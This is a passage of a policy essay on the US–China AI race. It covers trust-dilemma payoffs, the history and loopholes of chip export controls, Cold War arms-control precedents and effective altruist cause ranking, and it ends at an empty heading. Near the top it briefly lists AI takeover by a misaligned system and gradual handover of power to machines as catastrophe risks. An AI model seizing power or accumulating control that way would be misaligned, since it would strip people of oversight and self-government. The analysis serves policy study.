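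Controlling AI wouldn't make the winner safe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and better alignment directly addresses only the first, a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals. The other four are people misusing an obedient AI to seize power, rivals starting a preventive war, rapid change causing one institution after another to fail, and competition leading people to gradually hand over power to machines. Katzke and Futerman add that a small group in charge of a superintelligence could overthrow its own government. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China, but only if the United States remained a democracy.

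Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that coming first would bring decisive power. To gain such power, a country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and one successful theft could erase that lead. In 2025, they put AI companies' security at about level two or three out of five, where level five means a company can withstand the best-resourced state hackers.

### Would holding back pay?

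In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in three steps until mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for both sides. Katzke and Futerman offer similar payoffs. Both papers call the result a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

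These payoffs determine how much a country must trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 in every version, so holding back is worth *p* times the payoff from mutual restraint. Racing is worth *p* times the payoff from racing alone, plus (1 − *p*) times the payoff when both race.

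| Version of the payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | *p* above which holding back pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | Never |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | Never |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | Never |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11% |

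In the fourth row, for example, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than one third.

The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so 33% is not an estimate. In the third row, holding back is only as good as racing, even if the rival is certain to hold back. With these payoffs, making the race look more dangerous and the prize look smaller isn't enough to justify restraint. The case for restraint depends on the gains from cooperation, which are harder to demonstrate because the cooperation hasn't happened yet.

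In every version, racing is better if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, because they think such certainty is unrealistic and that one country's restraint would make the other more likely to hold back. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China doesn't appear to be racing in public, but they fear that American talk of a race could change that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helped write that paper, so it isn't an independent check on this point.

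### What they would do instead of racing

The three papers all favour cooperation but differ on what it might achieve. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against developing superintelligence. They think inspectors could verify it because the largest data centres are easy to see and look different from most civilian computing. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect, because a country that gains a lot from mutual restraint can tolerate some doubt about its rival's compliance.

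Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about limits on development. Better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually, so a treaty that relies on monitoring data centres might not last long. They suggest that countries start by sharing safety research, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Countries could share alignment research for the same reason, although some of it also makes AI more useful, and governments may hesitate to give that part to a rival.

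Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements with inspections and strong penalties, possibly including severe economic sanctions. They leave open whether countries should also threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Such threats might buy time for safety work, but they could also lead to a nuclear crisis.

### How the faction differs from disarmament groups

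Stop Killer Robots campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", which includes reducing people to data for a machine to act on. People in AI safety who oppose racing are more likely to start from human survival, and they often also appeal to national interest. Tegmark tells American readers that the entente strategy would damage US national security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue mainly from national self-interest, although they think the same arguments undermine the moral case for racing. A disarmament campaigner could welcome their conclusion but would not want the case for a ban to depend on whether it served US interests.

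AI safety opponents of racing also focus on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, while disarmament groups focus on weapons with some autonomy, which armies already use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss autonomous weapons, but mainly as a possible cause of nuclear war. Swarms of drones might do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or destroy an enemy's command posts and nuclear weapons very quickly. Stop Killer Robots objects to even one drone that chooses a person to kill.

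Katzke and Futerman would leave autonomous drones to a separate agreement because they think a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military technology from civilian technology, and when a country hasn't yet built the technology into its army and economy. A giant project to build superintelligence might meet both conditions. Their reasoning is awkward for disarmament campaigners because the software that lets a drone choose its own targets doesn't meet either condition very well.

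AI safety's opponents of racing and disarmament campaigners both want treaties, but they need different countries to sign them. Disarmament campaigners can begin with willing governments and hope stigma will influence the rest. A ban on superintelligence would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out, since those are the countries most likely to build it. Opponents of racing therefore have to persuade the great powers first. Tegmark would even have the United States and China jointly force weaker countries to comply. Stop Killer Robots would dislike this, because it doesn't want great powers to dictate terms.

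Opponents of racing in AI safety differ most sharply from disarmament groups over the use of force. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky said governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to protect an international moratorium. He wanted a worldwide halt rather than an American victory, but a movement that exists to reduce the harm done by weapons could hardly adopt his method. Katzke and Futerman think such strikes would probably be unnecessary, because governments that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, but they still expect the fear of war to help enforce the moratorium.

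Most opponents of racing don't object to armed forces as such. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders want to keep control of it, and his safety standards would still let a country seek military dominance with tools it can control. His position is far from WILPF's and closer to that of Stop Killer Robots, whose proposed treaty would also let armies use AI in many ways. He also supports a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

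### Cooperation on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute has worked on both AI safety and disarmament for more than a decade. Common Dreams (2018), reporting on that year's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, quoted Aguirre as wanting to avoid both "a terrible arms race" and a future of robots killing people. The institute's supporters at the time came from well outside the disarmament movement. Fortune (2018) listed Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda as board members.

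In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute sponsored a forum on autonomous weapons in New York with six governments, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. The institute reports that ministers and UN officials there called for states to begin negotiating a binding treaty at the CCW conference in November. Stop Killer Robots' *Advocacy briefing* asked governments for the same. At the end of October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Stop Killer Robots. The CCW conference then fell short of what both organisations wanted.

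This is good evidence that the institute and the disarmament movement can work together, but weaker evidence about the rest of the anti-race faction. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI concentrate on advanced AI, and their disagreements with disarmament groups over force and great-power enforcement do not seem to have caused a prominent public quarrel, perhaps because the two sides rarely work on the same treaty. A serious negotiation over superintelligence would make those disagreements harder to avoid, because governments would have to decide what to do about a country that refused to stop.

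## Can chip export controls do the work of arms control?

Unlike arms control, chip export controls let the United States slow China's AI development without China's agreement. But they don't limit what American companies build, so they can't end a race. People in AI safety who support them therefore have to show either that an American lead makes everyone safer or that the controls will help bring about an agreement later.

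### Why chips are a chokepoint

Unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy, advanced chips are products that very few companies can make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it.

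TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which the machine uses to print circuits on silicon. Older machines use 193-nanometre light. A factory can still print fairly fine circuits with them by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra step takes time and introduces defects, so fewer of the chips work.

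Because so few companies are involved, Washington needs help from only a handful of governments. It can also restrict foreign companies' sales directly through its "foreign direct product rule", under which a company in Taiwan may need an American licence to sell a chip made with American software or tools.

### The October 2022 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first sweeping rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. They also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make such chips.

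BIS scored each AI chip by multiplying the number of operations it could do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which had the same score but needed no licence because its connections were slower.

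BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, which brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,370 but had very fast memory, so it ran finished models well even though it was weak for training new ones. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own restrictions on chipmaking machines in 2023, and in December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more types of machine to its list.

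Several people behind the 2022 rules had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny founded it in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the AI safety community's largest funder. He and his colleagues Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan joined the Biden White House in 2021. Khan had mapped which countries supplied each part of the chip industry. Helen Toner, who now leads CSET, discussed the rules on Robert Wiblin's podcast in September 2025. The episode's summary describes CSET as influential in the analysis that led to them. These links later contributed to the accusation that effective altruists had stoked tension with China. But the first Trump administration had already used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, so CSET did not invent the approach.

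### Reversals in 2025

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide chip licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it would have controlled some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

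The administration also changed its mind about the H20, halting sales to China in April 2025 and allowing them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 if the U.S. government got a share of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the scale BIS introduced in 2022, more than three times the original threshold. The controls still cover Nvidia's newest chips, but they no longer prevent China from buying the kind of chip they were written to block.

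### Chip sales, smuggling and new rules in 2026

US officials approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of firms it believes China's military backs. Nvidia made almost 580,000 of the chips, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

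China has probably received far fewer chips than these figures suggest. The records are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At about $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

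Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but a BIS rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million on the BIS scale, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

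The two policies are hard to reconcile. BIS now wants to review a Malaysian data centre that offers Chinese customers the equivalent of 760 H200s, a few months after it approved 150,000 chips for Tencent. One defence of the difference is that data centres abroad may have newer chips than China is allowed to buy. Politics also mattered. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was scrambling to show it was tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

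On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. It was his first acknowledgement that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers who sell to data centres. One Singapore customer, Megaspeed, would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and Nvidia put the company on a no-ship list (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

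Huang's testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much. Projections Scott Alexander cites imply that smuggling cuts America's advantage in new computing power from 31-fold to tenfold. If so, smuggled chips would provide about two-thirds of the computing power China adds.

Republicans and Democrats on the committee were equally angry. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development in general, but she said no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to have American AI.

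Members of this Congress have proposed several bills that would tighten the controls:

- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location.
- The Remote Access Security Act would put cloud access to controlled chips under export law.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales.
- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China.

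Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Controlling chips or controlling the machines

Toner thinks Washington has focused on the wrong export controls. She considers the original case for controlling chipmaking machines sound, because China can't easily build its own advanced chip industry without them. But policymakers then shifted their attention to the chips themselves and implemented the controls on machines poorly.

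If China bought 100,000 H200s, it could use them immediately, but they would be obsolete in about five years. If it bought chipmaking machines instead, it would get nothing for a year or two, and then new chips every year. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China also takes customers away from Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers dependent on American software. Someone who accepted both points could support selling China chips but not the machines to make them.

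Whether this is wise depends largely on how soon AI becomes decisive. If superintelligence might arrive within two years, as some supporters of a US lead expect, the 100,000 chips matter a lot and a factory that starts production in 2029 hardly matters. If the competition will last for decades, the factory matters far more. Toner doubts there is a clear finish line, which helps explain her emphasis on machines.

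She also says there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what the controls are for. In her account, politicians could agree on hurting China without agreeing on a goal. Keeping chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories would require careful checks on a few buyers. Preserving an American lead in frontier models would require limits on China's total computing power. Using the controls as leverage in negotiations would require Washington to be willing to lift them.

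### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have almost certainly limited how much computing power Chinese companies have. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, not money. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in 2026 because it lacked capacity. The applications to ship 3.4 million chips also suggest that Chinese factories can't meet demand, although companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. Toner warned in 2025 that China exaggerates its chip production for strategic gain.

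It is harder to tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI development. The best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind the best American ones in December 2026, but nobody knows how close it would have been with unlimited chips. Chinese engineers may also have made their models more efficient because chips were scarce. Chip controls also do little to prevent the theft of models. Toner says the United States is not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models, and a thief needs far fewer chips to run a model than its developer needed to train it.

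There is also reasonable evidence that the controls spurred China's chip industry. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that a Chinese company had made without EUV machines. The following year Beijing set up a 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) chip investment fund. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. However, the Chinese government had set targets for self-sufficiency in chips as early as 2015, so it would have spent heavily anyway. The controls probably helped the industry in a way subsidies couldn't, by leaving Chinese customers with no better option than a domestic chip.

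Beijing seems to value those customers. In 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. A government worried only about falling behind this year would have bought as many as it could.

### Technology denial and negotiated limits

Both denial and negotiation have Cold War precedents. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

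| | US chip controls | CoCom | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | China has not agreed | The Soviet bloc had not agreed | Each member chose to join |
| Reciprocity | The US accepts no limit on its own AI | Western states accepted no limit on their own technology | Unequal: five states keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament |
| Verification | Licences, company checks and criminal investigations | Customs checks and intelligence | International inspections |
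| Duration | Until Washington changes its mind | 45 years | Indefinite since 1995, but a member can leave |
| Effect on trust | Negative | Negative, though arms talks continued | Inspections build trust, while slow disarmament erodes it |
| Restrained state's own production | A stronger reason to make chips at home | A reason to copy Western technology | Members may produce nuclear energy but not nuclear weapons |

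CoCom's history suggests that denial can last for decades if the main suppliers cooperate. The group had 17 members by the end, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. Even so, in the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the US government didn't expose the sale until 1987. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, and their industry stayed years behind. China is unlikely to repeat that failure because it has a far stronger civilian economy than the Soviet Union had and trades with the countries that are trying to restrain it.

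While CoCom was in force, the superpowers limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and abolished a class of shorter-range ones in 1987, the year of the Toshiba scandal. So rivals can reach arms agreements despite export controls. Each treaty limited both sides' weapons, and the 1987 treaty let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases. Neither treaty came from trading away CoCom's restrictions. CoCom ended only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and policy toward China can't be planned around a similar collapse.

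The NPT, by contrast, offered non-nuclear states something in return for giving up the bomb and accepting inspections. The treaty acknowledged their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each non-nuclear member also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build a bomb.

The bargain has serious faults. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. Many states think the nuclear powers have broken their promise to disarm, which is one reason disarmament campaigners pushed for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The NPT also relies on some denial, because a group of supplier countries restricts nuclear exports to states that refuse inspections. But most states that face those restrictions can get them lifted by accepting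 inspections.

China has no similar way to end the chip controls. A comparable bargain might offer it advanced chips for monitored civilian use if it accepted limits on training the most dangerous models. The United States would have to accept limits too. China is already a nuclear power and a close competitor in AI, so it would have little reason to join as a permanent "have-not".

### Are export controls "AI safety"?

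Zilan Qian's essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" argues that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who confuse the two damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese people, or assumed that Chinese people would support it. Someone in China who hears that "safety" means restricting China has good reason to distrust the next American who proposes a safety standard. Qian quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", which means that people's opinions depend on their position.

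*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply on the Substack newsletter Silicon Ranch, accepts much of this. It agrees that the controls create winners and losers and that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to help with them. But it argues that a policy can be political and still reduce the risk of extinction, because if fewer people control powerful AI, there are fewer chances for someone to lose control of it. People in different countries can accept this and still disagree about who should have the chips.

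The author also replies that containment doesn't prevent cooperation. In this view, the US government and RAND can work on controls while other organisations, such as the AI testing group METR, talk to Chinese developers. The author compares this to nuclear weapons, where countries can stop the spread of bombs and still work together on reactor safety and waste. The Cold War treaties support the general point that countries can talk and restrict at the same time. But the nuclear comparison is weaker as a defence of the current controls, since most states without nuclear weapons agreed to stay without them.

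The reply proposes ending all chip sales to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. Its author thinks controls that hold back Chinese frontier models hamper engagement unnecessarily, because current models seem well below the danger threshold. The judgement about danger has become harder to defend since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for fear of misuse. American officials have done the opposite of what the reply proposes, approving chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026 and then restricting cloud access.

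Qian's objection is strongest against calling the controls "safety", because that label hides a choice about who gets the technology. The choice doesn't always favour democracies. Toner notes that the United States approved huge data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which scores 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political freedom. The reply to Qian is stronger on substance, because a policy can reduce risk even if the people it restrains resent it. Whether export controls do so depends on how the United States uses its lead and how China reacts.

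### Could the controls help to bring about an agreement?

Some supporters hope the United States could trade the controls away for limits on dangerous AI. It has already traded some away, but it got magnets for relaxing controls on the H20 chip and a share of the revenue for relaxing those on the H200. Other governments have leverage too. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports, then suspended them after Trump met Xi Jinping. American leverage will also shrink as China's chip industry grows. Supporters who think an American lead is essential would find it hard to give up the controls that protect it, even for a good agreement.

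A more promising idea is to use technology developed to enforce the controls to verify a treaty later. A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. This would help to detect a chip that had been sold to Singapore and moved to Beijing, but it wouldn't show what the chip was doing.

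A treaty that limited training would also need a way to check how chips were used. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the record, so a developer who hid a large run would probably get caught. To know where the chips were, inspectors would have to track them from the factory.

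Export controls could make this easier, since governments would get used to tracking chips and Nvidia would build in the necessary features. They could also make it harder, because smuggling creates the uncounted stock of chips that inspectors fear. If the controls push China towards chips from Huawei, those chips won't have American tracking features. China has already reacted badly to American proposals for tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator cited them when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. China might accept the same location check in a treaty if its engineers had helped to design it and American data centres had to use it too.

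An agreement would also need some way to restrain American developers, and export law has proved surprisingly powerful for this. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading advocate of chip controls, withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that Washington now licenses frontier models in practice. China had no part in the order and gave up nothing in return, so it was not arms control. But the order suggests that the American government could enforce its own side of a treaty if it signed one.

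### Talks between the two governments

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Their first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Toner told Wiblin that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who were specialists on the United States and knew almost nothing about AI. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

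In September 2025 Toner said the two governments were "barely talking at all". A year later, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it isn't clear which incidents would count. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence. The White House said the two countries had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

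The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit any weapons either, but it was still worth having. An AI channel could prevent a disaster if, for example, a runaway program in one country began to attack networks in the other. But it is only a first step towards arms control, and the next one looks difficult. The US and China planned another exchange for November 2026, but no prominent reports of its results had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, and left their disputes over chips unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the same summit, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*).

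American diplomats also have reasons to doubt Chinese promises. Toner's example is a 2015 agreement in which Xi told Barack Obama that China would stop stealing American companies' trade secrets. She says the general view is that the theft resumed within months. That is a good reason to insist on verification, but not to refuse talks.

### Do the controls affect autonomous weapons?

The chip controls barely restrict autonomous weapons, because a drone needs very little computing power to recognise a target. Nvidia sells a small computer for robots, the Jetson Orin Nano, in a $249 kit. It can do at most 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 540 on the BIS scale. That is roughly a ninth of the 2022 threshold and a thirtieth of an H200's score. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it had found a Jetson Orin in a Russian V2U attack drone, even though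 the United States bans such sales to Russia.

Data-centre chips matter more at earlier stages, when an army could use them to train a drone's software or simulate thousands of battles. They matter most for systems that sort intelligence and suggest targets to commanders, since these may rely on large models. So the controls could slow some of the Chinese military AI that worries the Pentagon, including the kind of targeting tools that Stop Killer Robots opposes, but they would not slow the American versions.

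A government that wanted to keep autonomy out of cheap drones by controlling hardware would have to restrict cameras, motors and small processors that farmers, film-makers and toy companies buy in huge numbers.

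## Why does effective altruism rank autonomous weapons below AGI?

Effective altruists tend to rank AGI far above autonomous weapons because AGI might kill everyone, whereas the weapons alone probably wouldn't. They are trying to work out where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good, so a serious problem can still rank low. The order depends heavily on a few numbers that nobody can measure, especially the chance of extinction and the weight to give people who don't exist yet.

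### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created this test, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, developed it into a formula with researchers at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", but the ideas are the same:

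- Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they put into it.
- Neglectedness depends on how small those resources are now. An extra $1 million would double a budget of $1 million but add only 0.1% to a budget of $1 billion.

The formula multiplies the three:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

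The terms in the middle cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. The Malaria Consortium, for example, sends its first medicines to places where malaria is common and treatment is scarce, so later donations save fewer lives. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, if two problems are about the same size and one gets ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder.

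### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that autonomous weapons will kill 1 million people over the next few decades, and a 1% chance that AGI will kill all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 900,000 expected deaths from the weapons and 80 million from AGI. By this measure, AGI is nearly 90 times as important, even without counting future generations.

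Suppose that campaigners and researchers spend $10 million a year on autonomous weapons and $1 billion a year on AGI safety, and that doubling either budget would prevent 1% of the expected deaths. An extra $1 million would increase the weapons budget by 10% and prevent 900 deaths, or 0.1% of the 900,000 expected. It would increase the AGI budget by only 0.1% and prevent 800 deaths, or 0.001% of the 80 million expected. The greater neglect of autonomous weapons roughly offsets the greater importance of AGI, so a change in any of the assumptions could determine which ranks higher.

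| Assumption changed | Lives saved by $1 million on weapons | Lives saved by $1 million on AGI | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 800 | Weapons |
| Chance of extinction is 10% | 900 | 8,000 | AGI |
| Chance of extinction is 0.1% | 900 | 80 | Weapons |
| 100 future people count for each person alive | 900 | 80,800 | AGI |
| 100 future people count, but the chance of extinction is 0.001% | 900 | 81 | Weapons |
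| Doubling the weapons budget prevents only 0.01% of deaths | 9 | 800 | AGI |

The interests of future generations can outweigh every other consideration in the ranking. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills 100%. The second war is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but it is far worse if future people count, because nobody would be left to have descendants. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a deliberate oversimplification, that there could be a million future generations. If each were as large as today's population and counted equally, AGI would rank first in the example unless the chance of extinction was below about one in 90 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the ranking would then depend almost entirely on the decision to count future people.

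80,000 Hours thinks AI would plausibly still be a top priority for someone who cared only about people alive today, provided they expected AGI to arrive as soon as 2030. The second row of the table shows why, since a 10% chance of extinction puts AGI above autonomous weapons even without counting future people.

A problem's score also depends on how people define it. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health. "Persuading two nuclear powers to keep AI out of launch decisions" might therefore beat "military AI". People within the movement also disagree about the formula. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. This might apply to a treaty campaign, which may get good returns only once it has enough staff to lobby many governments at once.

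### What the main organisations say and fund

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as a top problem since 2016. As of March 2026, its list began with AI systems that seize power, people who use AI to seize power, and catastrophic pandemics. None of the main entries was specifically about autonomous weapons, and the nearest, war between great powers, was further down. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* says that reducing the risk of such a war seems very difficult, but that people could solve specific technical problems to make weapons systems safer.

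Coefficient Giving also starts from extreme outcomes. In a call for proposals republished by the grants website Granted AI, it lists risks it wants to reduce, such as misaligned AI permanently disempowering humanity or driving it extinct. The list is explicitly incomplete, so a project on military AI could presumably qualify if it might prevent a catastrophe.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget for 2026 is about $1 billion, more than a hundred times the income of Stop Killer Robots' association. Even its grant to a single think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, came to $5.75 million a year, compared with the association's roughly 3 million Swiss francs. Coefficient Giving's total doesn't show how much, if any, goes to work on autonomous weapons. But autonomous weapons are clearly the more neglected problem, so the case for ranking them lower has to rest on importance or tractability.

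Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thinks donors should pay attention to military AI but not focus on a ban. Its researcher Christian Ruhl argues in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022) that "killer robots" get more media attention and funding than the strategic risks that worry him most, meaning effects on the likelihood of nuclear war, great-power war and AGI catastrophe. For instance, automated forces might leave commanders too little time to think, or officers might trust a faulty warning because a computer produced it.

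Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* recommends research on these risks and "confidence-building measures", which make rivals' behaviour easier to predict. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding or harassing each other at sea. Ruhl would focus on the countries most likely to build autonomous systems, possibly starting with talks between two of them, and would worry less about including everyone. Founders Pledge has also made the case for the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies military uses of new technology.

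Events since 2022 give Ruhl some support. The CCW has still not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, while Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents. But neither step limits autonomous weapons. Two countries with a hotline could both still use drones that hunt people, so Ruhl's measures would not address the disarmament movement's main complaint.

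### Aguirre's argument for caring about autonomous weapons

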